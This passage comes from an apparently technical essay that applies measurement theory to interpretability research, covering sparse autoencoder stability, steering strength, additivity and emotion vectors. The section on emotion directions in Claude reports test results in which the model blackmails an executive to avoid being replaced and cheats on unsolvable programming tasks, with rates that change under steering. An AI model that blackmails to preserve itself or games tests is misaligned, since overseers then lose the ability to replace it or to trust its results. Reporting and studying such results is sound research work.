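Sparse autoencoders appear to offer a way to choose among the possible directions. Suppose a dictionary of directions W rebuilds an activation as Wz, where z holds the weights. For any invertible matrix B, the dictionary WB with the weights B⁻¹z rebuilds it equally well. But if B mixes the weights, usually fewer of them are zero. The only changes that leave a standard sparsity penalty the same for every z are reordering the weights and changing their signs.

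Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, turn this into a two-step argument. Identifiability theory shows that, under certain assumptions, a network trained on classification recovers the underlying features up to a linear map. If the features are sparse enough, a sparse code can then recover each of them, leaving only their order undetermined. The argument assumes that a set of underlying features generated the data, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat controversial.

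The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder directions and between the decoder directions. For Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features per autoencoder, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

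Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. So a clear label is not evidence that another autoencoder would learn the same feature.

Some of this instability may come from imperfect training rather than from equally good alternatives. Longer training increased the overlap, which was also higher for autoencoders that used ReLU and a standard sparsity penalty than for those that kept a fixed number of the largest weights. But larger dictionaries had less overlap, so making the dictionary bigger is unlikely to solve the problem.

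Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features were also more often about spelling or punctuation than about meaning.

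Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in each autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training often finds the same subspace but different axes within it. This suggests that we can sometimes identify a subspace when we can't identify a single feature. However, by the team's measure, the unstable features take up about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing their subspace does little to locate any one concept.

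The size of the dictionary matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed some information. But features in the larger ones were often combinations. Another autoencoder, trained on the features themselves, split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

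Their example of coloured shapes shows why. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape has six features and uses two of them to rebuild a blue square. If the dictionary instead has a feature for each of the nine combinations, it uses only one. Both can rebuild the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, which has no separate feature for blue. Stability across seeds therefore doesn't establish that a feature is a basic unit, because every training run may learn the same combinations.

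### Recovering concepts from what changes

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gets a stronger result by using pairs of texts. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same. The autoencoder is trained to account for the difference between the two activations with as few changed concepts as possible, without labels for which concepts changed.

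They first make three assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions for the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions.
- The changes in the data span all the varying concepts.

Under these assumptions, an autoencoder that perfectly rebuilds the differences recovers the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear map. This isn't enough to isolate a concept, because one of the recovered coordinates could be the sum of size and danger.

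Requiring sparsity rules out most of the remaining changes of description. Suppose one pair of texts differs only in size, by 2, and another differs only in danger, by 3. With size and danger as the coordinates, the differences are (2, 0) and (0, 3), with one non-zero entry each. If we replace size with size plus danger, they become (2, 0) and (3, 3), so the average number of non-zero entries rises from 1 to 1.5. Joshi and colleagues prove that any mixing of the concepts raises this average, so the only changes left are reordering and rescaling.

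The proof's fourth assumption is that the changes are varied enough. Across the pairs in which a given concept stays fixed, every other concept must change at least once. If size and danger always changed together, coordinates that mixed them might be just as sparse as the right ones. The amounts by which concepts change must also vary continuously. If size and danger always changed by equal amounts, the difference between them would never change, and the wrong coordinates would look sparser than the right ones.

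This comes close to an interval scale for each concept. The unit is arbitrary, and so is the zero, because the method uses only differences. The sign is also arbitrary, so we have to look at examples to find out which end of a size coordinate means "large". We also have to work out which coordinate is size, since the theorem doesn't fix the order of the coordinates.

The result requires that the concepts fit the assumptions, that the autoencoder find the best possible solution, and that the researcher set the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes, which is normally unknown. Still, unlike a high reconstruction score, it shows what we would need to check before calling a direction the one for size.

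### When do two interpretations agree?

Claims about whole algorithms also have a uniqueness problem. Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same circuit (the part of a network responsible for some behaviour), and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

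To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each network's own variant should be closer about half the time. The *congruity* score is 1 in that case, 0.2 if each network's own variant is closer 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

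Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

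They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the kind of sentence about giving that Sutter and colleagues used. Earlier studies had found different circuits for these sentences in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms, because models in the same family also share much of their architecture and training data, which could by themselves make their activations similar.

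The method works best for extending an interpretation we already have. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, and we have good evidence about how the small one compares the sizes of animals, we can apply that evidence to the large one. But a high score for two models we don't understand would not be evidence about whether either of them represents size.

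## What does successful steering establish?

Steering seems a more direct way to learn about a model than comparing its activations with another network's, because we change an activation and watch what the model does. We can also report the steering strength, α in h + αv, and we describe a larger α as adding more of the concept. But we need to know what α measures before we can say that doubling it adds twice as much of the concept.

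### What the steering strength measures

The number α measures how far we have pushed the activation along v. Pushing by 2v and then by 3v has the same result as pushing by 5v, so pushes add like the lengths of rods laid end to end, and we can measure them on a ratio scale with the length of v as the unit. This holds for every vector, including a random one, so we learn nothing about the model from it. To treat α as an amount of formality, for example, we have to look at how the model responds.

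To call one output "twice as formal" as another, we would need a zero that means no formality at all. An unsteered model (α = 0) already writes with some formality, so this zero is a convention, like 0 °C. At most, we could say that one intervention changed the formality twice as much as another, and that requires equal steps in α to have equal effects. If we steer along several directions or at several layers at once, we also need to know whether the effects are additive.

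*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the target concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as α increases, so a step in the middle of the curve changes the probability more than an equal step at either end. But probability may be the wrong scale, because steps that are equal in log-odds can be unequal in probability. Suppose each step adds 1 to the log-odds of a formal word against an informal one. Starting from even odds, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, which are increases of 0.23, 0.15 and 0.07. Equal steps at the final activation always add equal amounts to the log-odds, as they did for "queen" and "king", but equal steps at an earlier layer may not. If we choose log-odds only because they make the steps equal, the equality comes from our choice of scale.

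*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used automated graders to score a model's answers at steering strengths (α) from 1 to 20. Most traits became more pronounced at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength, and then faded, while the answers' coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few traits, mostly to do with style or formatting, did benefit from stronger steering. One likely reason for the declines is that steering can push an activation further than any real input would, whereas an interchange intervention uses a value that the model computed for another input. No increasing rescaling of α can turn a rise and fall into a steady rise, so over the whole range α is usually not even an ordinal scale of how strongly the model expresses the trait, though it may be one below the peak.

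The curve also depends on the situation. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a theorem about a simplified model in which the context stretches or shifts the strength axis. The paper therefore distinguishes a vector's potency, the strength at which the response is halfway up its curve, from whether the output is still coherent at that strength. Suppose the response follows the S-shaped curve above, with its midpoint at α = 1 in conversation and at α = 2 in a longer task. At α = 1 the responses are 0.50 and 0.27, so steering seems almost twice as effective in conversation. At α = 3 they are 0.88 and 0.73, a ratio of only 1.2. Neither ratio describes the vector, because both result from the same one-unit shift between the curves.

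### Do the effects of two pushes add up?

Two steering interventions can interfere with each other. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) traces this to the points where a network multiplies one quantity by another, as attention does. For example, if the quantities are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Raising the 3 to 4 adds 4 to the product, and raising the 4 to 5 adds 3, but doing both raises it to 20, an increase of 8 instead of 7.

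Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, works out when such interference is small. We push several components at once with overall strength ε, record the change in the output, and divide it by ε. The result is the sum of the components' separate effects plus an error of at most

(L/2)·ε·D² + τ/ε + ν.

Here L is an upper bound on how sharply the response curves, D² is the average squared length of the combined push when ε = 1, τ is measurement error that doesn't shrink with the push, and ν is the remaining sampling error. If LD² is 2 and τ is 0.01, the first two terms add up to 0.2 at ε = 0.1. They add up to 1.01 at ε = 1, where most of the total comes from curvature, and also at ε = 0.01, where most of it comes from measurement error.

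Any smooth network responds additively to small enough pushes, whatever the directions stand for. So additivity is informative only at the strengths researchers use, and there the evidence is mixed. Erramilli tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which should continue with "Bob". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that promote the right name and eight backup heads. Removing the three lowered the logit of "Bob" relative to "Alice" by 0.463, and removing the eight lowered it by 0.350. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.869, rather than the 0.813 expected if the effects added up, because the backup heads matter much more once the main ones are gone.

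Steering may have more predictable effects than removing whole heads, which is a drastic change. Erramilli also computed a direction from one contrast between two kinds of request at each of eight layers of Qwen2.5 7B, then pushed along different combinations of them. An additive formula predicted how far the model leaned towards refusing, with an R² of 0.983 on new combinations and new prompts. Adding all 28 products of pairs of layers didn't detectably improve the predictions. However, all eight directions came from the same contrast, so we can't infer that pushes for two different concepts add up. The test strength of 0.75 also lay between the two strengths used to fit the formula (0.5 and 1). And because the formula included corrections for strength, it could fit well even if doubling a push didn't double its effect.

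*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports another case of nearly additive effects, for interventions on three groups of attention heads. Adding interaction terms raised the share of variance explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%, leaving over 40% unexplained either way.

Some claims about effects can hold even when equal increases in steering strength don't produce equal increases in effect. In a small transformer trained on artificial data, Erramilli predicted the effects of large pushes from the model's response to tiny ones. The real effects were smaller than predicted, but multiplying every prediction by the same fitted number raised the R² from 0.818 to 0.960, because the components' effects fell short of the predictions in roughly the same proportion. We could therefore say that one component mattered twice as much as another at either strength, although doubling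 a push less than doubled its effect.

Additivity, like angles and lengths, also depends on the coordinates we use to describe the activations. Erramilli used transformers compiled from known programs, two of which detect the letter A followed by B. If one of our coordinates is the finished detector, an additive formula predicts the output perfectly. If we describe the same program using only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive formula explains about half the variance, and we need the product of the two coordinates to explain the rest.

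Moving the intended quantity also doesn't show that we moved nothing else. Erramilli trained a transformer on sequences generated by two independent hidden processes and steered its estimate of the first. Steering along a mixture of the two directions cut the error in that estimate from 25.02 to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with the right direction alone. But it also raised the unintended movement of the second estimate from 0.037 to 0.079. If we measured only the first estimate, the mixed direction would look like a slightly weaker version of the right one. The steering vectors for correctness that reversed when answer mass conflicted with the label are a more serious case of the same problem.

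### Steering across 17 models

A scale also needs a unit that means the same thing wherever we use it. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how easily this requirement is violated when we compare models. They examined 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For steering, they used 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. The direction for Paris is the average activation for sentences about Paris minus the average for neutral sentences. They added this direction to the model's activations while it read neutral prompts, and measured how much the log-probability of words like "Eiffel" rose relative to that of words associated with Tokyo.

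The first experiment followed common practice by using the direction at its original length, with a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, and recording the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew steadily across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which seemed to show that larger models were easier to steer. But the same coefficient pushed each model by a different amount relative to its activations. The direction's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear trend by size, so comparing the models at the same coefficient does not show which is easier to steer.

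Wu and colleagues instead steered with h + c‖h‖v̂, where ‖h‖ is the activation's length and v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. At c = 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation in every model. This is a better unit, but it depends on ordinary length, which would change if the coordinates were stretched. They also acknowledge that pushes of equal relative length may affect models' behavior differently.

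With this unit, the effect rose and then fell as c increased, and it peaked at different strengths in different models, so a fixed strength could test one model at its peak and another well past it. The choice of layer also matters. To avoid choosing either by hand, Wu and colleagues picked the layer and strength that worked best for some of the concepts and used them to test the others. A concept passed if steering along its direction favoured it over its partner, steering along the partner's direction did the opposite, and steering along random directions did neither.

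| Qwen3 model | Pass rate at a fixed layer and strength | Pass rate at a layer and strength chosen on other concepts | Average effect at the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The two sets of pass rates come from different analyses, so we shouldn't compare them entry by entry, but under the fixed setting, steering would have appeared to get erratically worse as models got larger. Every model did best when steered about 80% of the way through its layers, the deepest of the three positions searched. The average effect was clearly positive at every size, and ranged from 4.5 to 22.9 in the five models with 24 billion parameters or more.

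For the five Qwen3 models, the effect grew by an estimated 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues rightly describe this as no detectable trend, not as evidence of no trend. But the interval is too narrow for a claim about size in general, because it accounts for uncertainty from the choice of concepts but not from the choice of models. If we fit a line to the five averages in the table, the slope is again about 0.30, but its interval runs from −3.7 to +4.3, so we can't learn much about the effect of size from five separately trained models.

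Their explanation of the original trend is also less well supported than it sounds. They conclude that the trend required raw units, a poor readout and a fixed setting together, so correcting any one of these removes it. As evidence, they tested all four combinations of raw or rescaled units and fixed or chosen settings, and none had a significant trend. But all four used the improved readout, so the comparison can't show what happens when only the units or only the setting is corrected. It also has little statistical power. The interval with both corrections runs from −2.87 to +4.05, and the one with neither runs from −0.02 to +0.62, which barely includes zero. The estimated slope is higher with the corrections (0.31) than without them (0.22). The units were certainly not comparable, but it is still unclear whether that produced the trend.

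It is also unclear how much these directions have to do with Paris as a place. Many of the sentences used to find them mention Paris by name, and the test counts words associated with the city, so steering late in the network might do little more than make those words more likely. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out of the sentences and using tests that don't depend on particular words.

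### Maps, numbers and languages

The audit covered three other findings that researchers often present as parallels between language models and brains. Only the map of places held consistently. Wu and colleagues used 45 cities and tested each probe only on cities left out of its training. The R² for latitude and longitude was between 0.43 and 0.68 in all 17 models, and near zero when the coordinates were shuffled. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to the method, since reading out a location involves no choice of neurons or steering strength. But because the method doesn't intervene on the model, the result supports only the claim that location can be read out. Shuffling also doesn't rule out Gurnee and Tegmark's alternative, that the probe supplies the coordinates.

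All 17 models had neurons that tracked the size of a number from 1 to 40. The best neuron's correlation with the number was between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers not used to select it. Some neurons in animals respond most to a particular number, and whether Wu and colleagues found such peaked neurons in the models, or only neurons whose response rises steadily with the number, depended on their search method. Ranking neurons by their correlation with the number found only the rising kind. This method was almost bound to miss peaked neurons, because a neuron that responds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 to the numbers 1 to 5 has a correlation of zero. When they fitted curves instead of lines, they found peaked neurons in every model. These were common among the 30 best neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare in Qwen.

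A steadily rising neuron preserves the order of the numbers by itself, but a neuron that peaks at 3 gives the same response to 2 and 4, so preserving the order takes several neurons together. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the peaked neurons also responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen" (correlations of 0.59–0.70, compared with 0.30–0.51 for random neurons), so they don't just detect particular digits.

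For languages, the choice of method changed the result. Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by how much they affected the model's predictions in Chinese or in English, then switched off the top ones. Switching off the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons clearly harmed English more in only five. They then ranked neurons by how active they were in each language and tested nine models. This time the English neurons passed this test in seven models, and so did the Chinese neurons, with two Qwen models failing. The two rankings measure different things, because a neuron can be very active during English text without the predictions depending on it. Both results support the claim that some neurons matter more for one language, but neither supports the claim that models localise Chinese better than English.

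### Is the steering vector unique?

Even if a vector v steers reliably, others might steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many always do. When α is small, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by approximately αJv. The Jacobian J is a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation. Each number in J is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that entry. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then J(v + cu) = Jv for every number c, so adding any multiple of u to v leaves the approximate effect unchanged. The set of all such vectors u is the *null space* of J.

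The algebra is correct, but J may have no null space beyond the zero vector. With roughly 50,000 tokens, Ju = 0 places 50,000 conditions on the 4,096 entries of u. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) sends only (0, 0) to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same u would have to satisfy Ju = 0 for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support their assumption by estimating that 94% of Llama's dimensions and 86% of Qwen's have no effect. Their formula instead gives 98.6% and 93.2% for the ranks they report. The larger problem is that they measured how activations vary over 200 prompts, not how the logits respond to changes in the activations. If each prompt supplies one activation, the 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions will seem to have no effect, whatever the model does. A direction in which activations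 don't normally vary can still have a large effect when we change the activations along it, as the dormant directions behind interpretability illusions do.

We can make a better case for their conclusion by starting from what researchers usually measure, such as a classifier's formality score, which is a single number. When we add a small steering vector v to the activations, the score changes on average by about w·v for some vector w. Changing v at right angles to w doesn't affect w·v, so in 4,096 dimensions v can still vary in 4,095 independent directions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that we measure size with the weights (1, −1) and danger with (0, 1). Adding either (1, 0) or (2, 1) to an activation raises size by 1, but only (2, 1) raises danger, so we can't tell the two vectors apart unless we measure danger too. Each additional measurement removes at most one independent direction, so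 a few scores can't single out a vector in 4,096 dimensions.

The experiments are less convincing than this argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They steered with v, and with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the texts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. That is close to the 0.11 we would expect by chance from two independent samples of 100 texts produced with the same vector.

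The random vector made little or no difference, but it may have been too short to matter. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns v by less than 6 degrees and makes it 0.5% longer. A vector from the null space would not have moved the logits, but when Venkatesh and Kurapath used a random vector as long as v, it moved them 54–105% as far as v had.

They point out that adding this vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with another random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two changes was between 0.47 and 0.73. But replacing v both removes v and adds a new vector, which moves the activation √2 times as far. If every direction mattered equally, we would expect a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were mostly lower, which is some evidence that a random direction matters less than v in Llama,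 but not that it has no effect.

Several results also exceed the 0.2 threshold. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random vectors for each trait, d averaged between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a comparison of prompt types, some values for truthfulness and agreeableness were around 0.7. They attribute these values to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but d already divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make d smaller.

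The paper compares two ways of finding a vector: taking the average difference between contrasting prompts, and taking the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced texts that differed by a d of only 0.19. The angle between the vectors is 123 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to 180 degrees, so they are not "nearly opposite", as the paper describes them. A direction of greatest variation also has no natural sign, so the cosine could equally have been +0.54.

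The sign is a further problem because, in the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect. If a vector's sign is arbitrary, so is whether it raises or lowers sentiment. It would then be surprising for its effect to match the other vector's, unless neither vector affected sentiment much. We could check this by comparing both with no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the unsteered scores in one graph, but their effect sizes compare steered texts only with other steered texts. Their logit measurements show that v changes the model's predictions considerably, but not that it changes the trait.

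### Emotion directions in Claude

The most detailed steering results from a leading laboratory concern emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. They conclude only that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour, and take no position on whether it feels anything.

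Subtracting the average makes the zero point depend on the list of emotions. Suppose that on one coordinate "angry" is at 1, "sad" at 2 and "calm" at 6. The average is 3, so "calm" gets +3. If we add "serene" to the list at 7, the average becomes 4 and "calm" gets only +2. The difference between "calm" and "angry" is 5 either way. A calm score of zero therefore means that a response is as calm as the average story, not that it has no calm, so we can't say one response is twice as calm as another.

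There is good evidence for order. The score for "terrified" was higher when a user reported a dangerous dose of a painkiller than when the user reported a safe one, although the messages differed by only one digit. For 45 of the emotions, the two directions in which the 171 vectors varied most also correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and intensity (0.66). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar study of Llama and Qwen models, in which steering for pleasantness or intensity shifted the text's tone steadily in the expected direction.

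To test whether the model uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each of 64 activities an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time instead of half the time. Correlations between emotion scores and preferences were much the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe at another layer would have been about as accurate, so a probe's accuracy is little evidence of where the model uses the information.

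However, the steering in the preference experiment may have been too strong to test this cleanly. It used steering vectors half as long as a typical activation. At this strength, the model's descriptions of activities lost much of their content. When asked about defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering, it wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the activity rather than rating the same activity more highly.

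The behavioural tests used much smaller pushes, at most a tenth of a typical activation's length. In one test, the model handles a company's email and learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

| Vector | Strength −0.05 | No steering | Strength +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
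| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

For "desperate", the first step raises the blackmail rate by 22 percentage points and the second raises it by 50. The steps could still be equal in log-odds. The second step multiplies the odds of blackmail by about nine. If the first step did the same, the blackmail rate at the lowest strength would be 3%, and a sample of 50 runs would contain no blackmail about a fifth of the time. We can't tell from three strengths whether desperation has equal steps, because the answer depends on how we measure its effect.

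Other vectors don't even preserve order. With the "angry" vector, blackmail was most common at a strength of about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which the test doesn't count as blackmail. The blackmail rate fell even though the model's behaviour got worse, so a falling curve can come from the choice of which outcome to measure as well as from incoherent output.

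In a set of programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly, changing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. It is meaningful to call this a fourteen-fold increase because the rate is a proportion with a true zero. It doesn't follow that the model was fourteen times as desperate, or twice as desperate at 0.1 as at 0.05.

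These experiments strongly support a claim about use, but they don't identify a unique direction for each emotion. The main findings held whether or not the researchers removed directions derived from neutral dialogues, so at least two different vectors for each emotion have similar effects. Steering with different emotions can also produce the same behaviour. On one programming task, the model cheated every time when steered towards "desperate" and every time when steered away from "calm", but its reasoning stayed composed in the first case and was full of capital letters and exclamations in the second. The rate of cheating alone would therefore give no reason to call one direction desperation and the other a lack of calm.

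Combining the two vectors would test spacing better than steering with either alone. We could apply "desperate" and "calm" at three strengths each and rank the nine combinations by how often the model cheats. Only the order of the nine rates would matter, so we could record them as percentages or log-odds. If the ranking violated double cancellation, as the nine tones did, we could not assign amounts to the six strengths that would make the two effects additive. If a finer grid of strengths also satisfied the axioms, we could use the order alone to determine whether the step from 0 to 0.05 adds as much desperation as the step from 0.05 to 0.1.

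## Is this the right standard?

We could test whether the effects of "desperate" and "calm" steering are additive by ranking nine combinations of the two by how often the model cheats, but only if we get the ranking right. If we estimate each rate from 50 runs, and two of the true rates are 30% and 34%, our estimates will put those two in the wrong order about three times in ten. Axioms about exact comparisons may therefore seem a poor standard for data this noisy.

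### Axioms and noisy data

No large set of real judgements satisfies the axioms exactly. If one intransitive answer meant that a model doesn't represent size, we would have to say the same of people.

The usual remedy is to state the axioms for probabilities instead of single answers. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a model names a when we ask whether a or b is larger, using a randomly chosen wording. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if p(a, b) and p(b, c) are both at least 1/2, then p(a, c) is too. Under the same condition, the strong version requires p(a, c) to be at least as large as the larger of p(a, b) and p(b, c).

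To test such a constraint, we find the probabilities that satisfy it and best fit the answers. We then calculate how often they would produce a violation at least as large as the one we saw. Suppose that in 100 wordings of each question, a model calls the horse larger than the cow 60 times and the cow larger than the zebra 60 times, but the horse larger than the zebra only 44 times. The best-fitting probabilities under weak stochastic transitivity are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With a probability of 0.5, we would get 44 or fewer out of 100 about 14% of the time, so noise could easily explain the violation. With the same proportions in 1,000 wordings, we would get a result this low less than once in 10,000 times.

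If we can't ask each question hundreds of times, we can count cycles, in which the model puts a above b, b above c, and c above a. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Three animals then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e), while two wordings of one question get different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Cycles should therefore be half as common as disagreements, or rarer still if the model makes fewer mistakes about animals that differ more in size. Twenty animals make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If two wordings disagree on 34 pairs, noise predicts at most about 102 cycles. Finding 95 would be no cause for concern, but 200 would be hard to put down to noise. (The triples share pairs, so we would need a simulation to find how much the count varies by chance.)

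Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, points out that data may pass every axiom we can test and still have no numerical representation. A more direct check is to write each comparison as an inequality between unknown numbers and see whether the inequalities have a solution. If the data are noisy, we can also find the smallest number of comparisons that would have to change for a solution to exist. For the nine tones that violated double cancellation, swapping ranks 4 and 5 is enough. The values 0, 3 and 5 for the intensities and 0, 4 and 6.5 for the frequencies then reproduce the whole ranking. So the original ranking is evidence against additivity only if the listener reliably hears the weak high-frequency tone as quieter than the strong low-frequency one.

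More data will not remove a systematic violation. Rizza describes experiments in which listeners produced the average of two tones and consistently gave a different answer when they heard the tones in reverse order.

What counts as noise in a language model is partly up to us. The same weights and text give the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences, so most variation comes from the wording or from sampling the output. If a model ranks the zebra above the horse only in sentences about safaris, this may be a real effect of context rather than noise, and averaging over wordings would hide it.

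### Validating the procedure

Another complaint is that the theory reduces measurement to a mapping and leaves out the work of measuring, such as building reliable instruments and dealing with error. Heilmann's *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement* avoids this complaint by treating the theory as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent a concept. The things compared need not be physical. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that personal identity over time depends on degrees of psychological continuity between a person's successive selves. The theorems give the conditions that comparisons of continuity would have to meet for numbers to represent these degrees.

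Heilmann also recommends working backwards from numbers already in use to the relations that would justify them, as with the rates at which economists discount the future. This approach suits probe scores. Before calling one answer "half as dishonest" as another, we would have to say which comparisons of dishonesty could serve the same purpose as joining rods end to end does in measuring length.

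Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, similarly argues that the theory is about measurability, not measuring. For example, one of the theory's theorems allows a scale type that no known procedure produces. It falls between interval and ratio scales, and we could add any number to its values but multiply them only by, say, powers of 2.

This defence succeeds, but it gives us no evidence about any particular model, since no theorem can show that a model's activations satisfy the theorem's axioms. Vessonen, in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, proposes a division of labour. The representational theory establishes that we can interpret the numbers if certain conditions hold, and psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and questionnaires, helps to find out whether they do.

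Psychometricians first check whether a score is *reliable*, meaning that little of its variation is measurement error. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with test length. Mechanistic Validity, a website that applies such ideas to neural networks, gives the example of a score with a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts, which should rise to 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75 on 100. Psychometricians also check for *invariance*, which means that the same amount of the quantity gets the same score in different groups of people. Here, the groups would be different models.

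A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several concepts by several methods. Measurements of the same concept by different methods should correlate (*convergent validity*), and they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different concepts do (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these criteria to 56 benchmarks by checking whether those meant to test the same ability rank models similarly.

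Martorell and Bianchi's study already has this design, with four concepts each measured by two methods, probes and self-ratings. The self-ratings fail the test of discriminant validity because the probe that best matched a rating was the one for the same concept barely more often than expected by chance.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why a probe's accuracy can't reveal this problem. Suppose we want to measure whether a restaurant review praises the service (T = 1) or not (T = 0), and let N = 1 if it praises the food and 0 if not. One probe gives the score T and another gives T + 0.5N. With a cut-off of 0.75, both classify the service perfectly. Now suppose that half the reviewers at each of two restaurants praise the service, but 90% praise the food at one and 10% at the other. The second probe gives the restaurants average scores of 0.95 and 0.55. To detect the fault, we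 have to hold the opinion of the service fixed and vary the opinion of the food.

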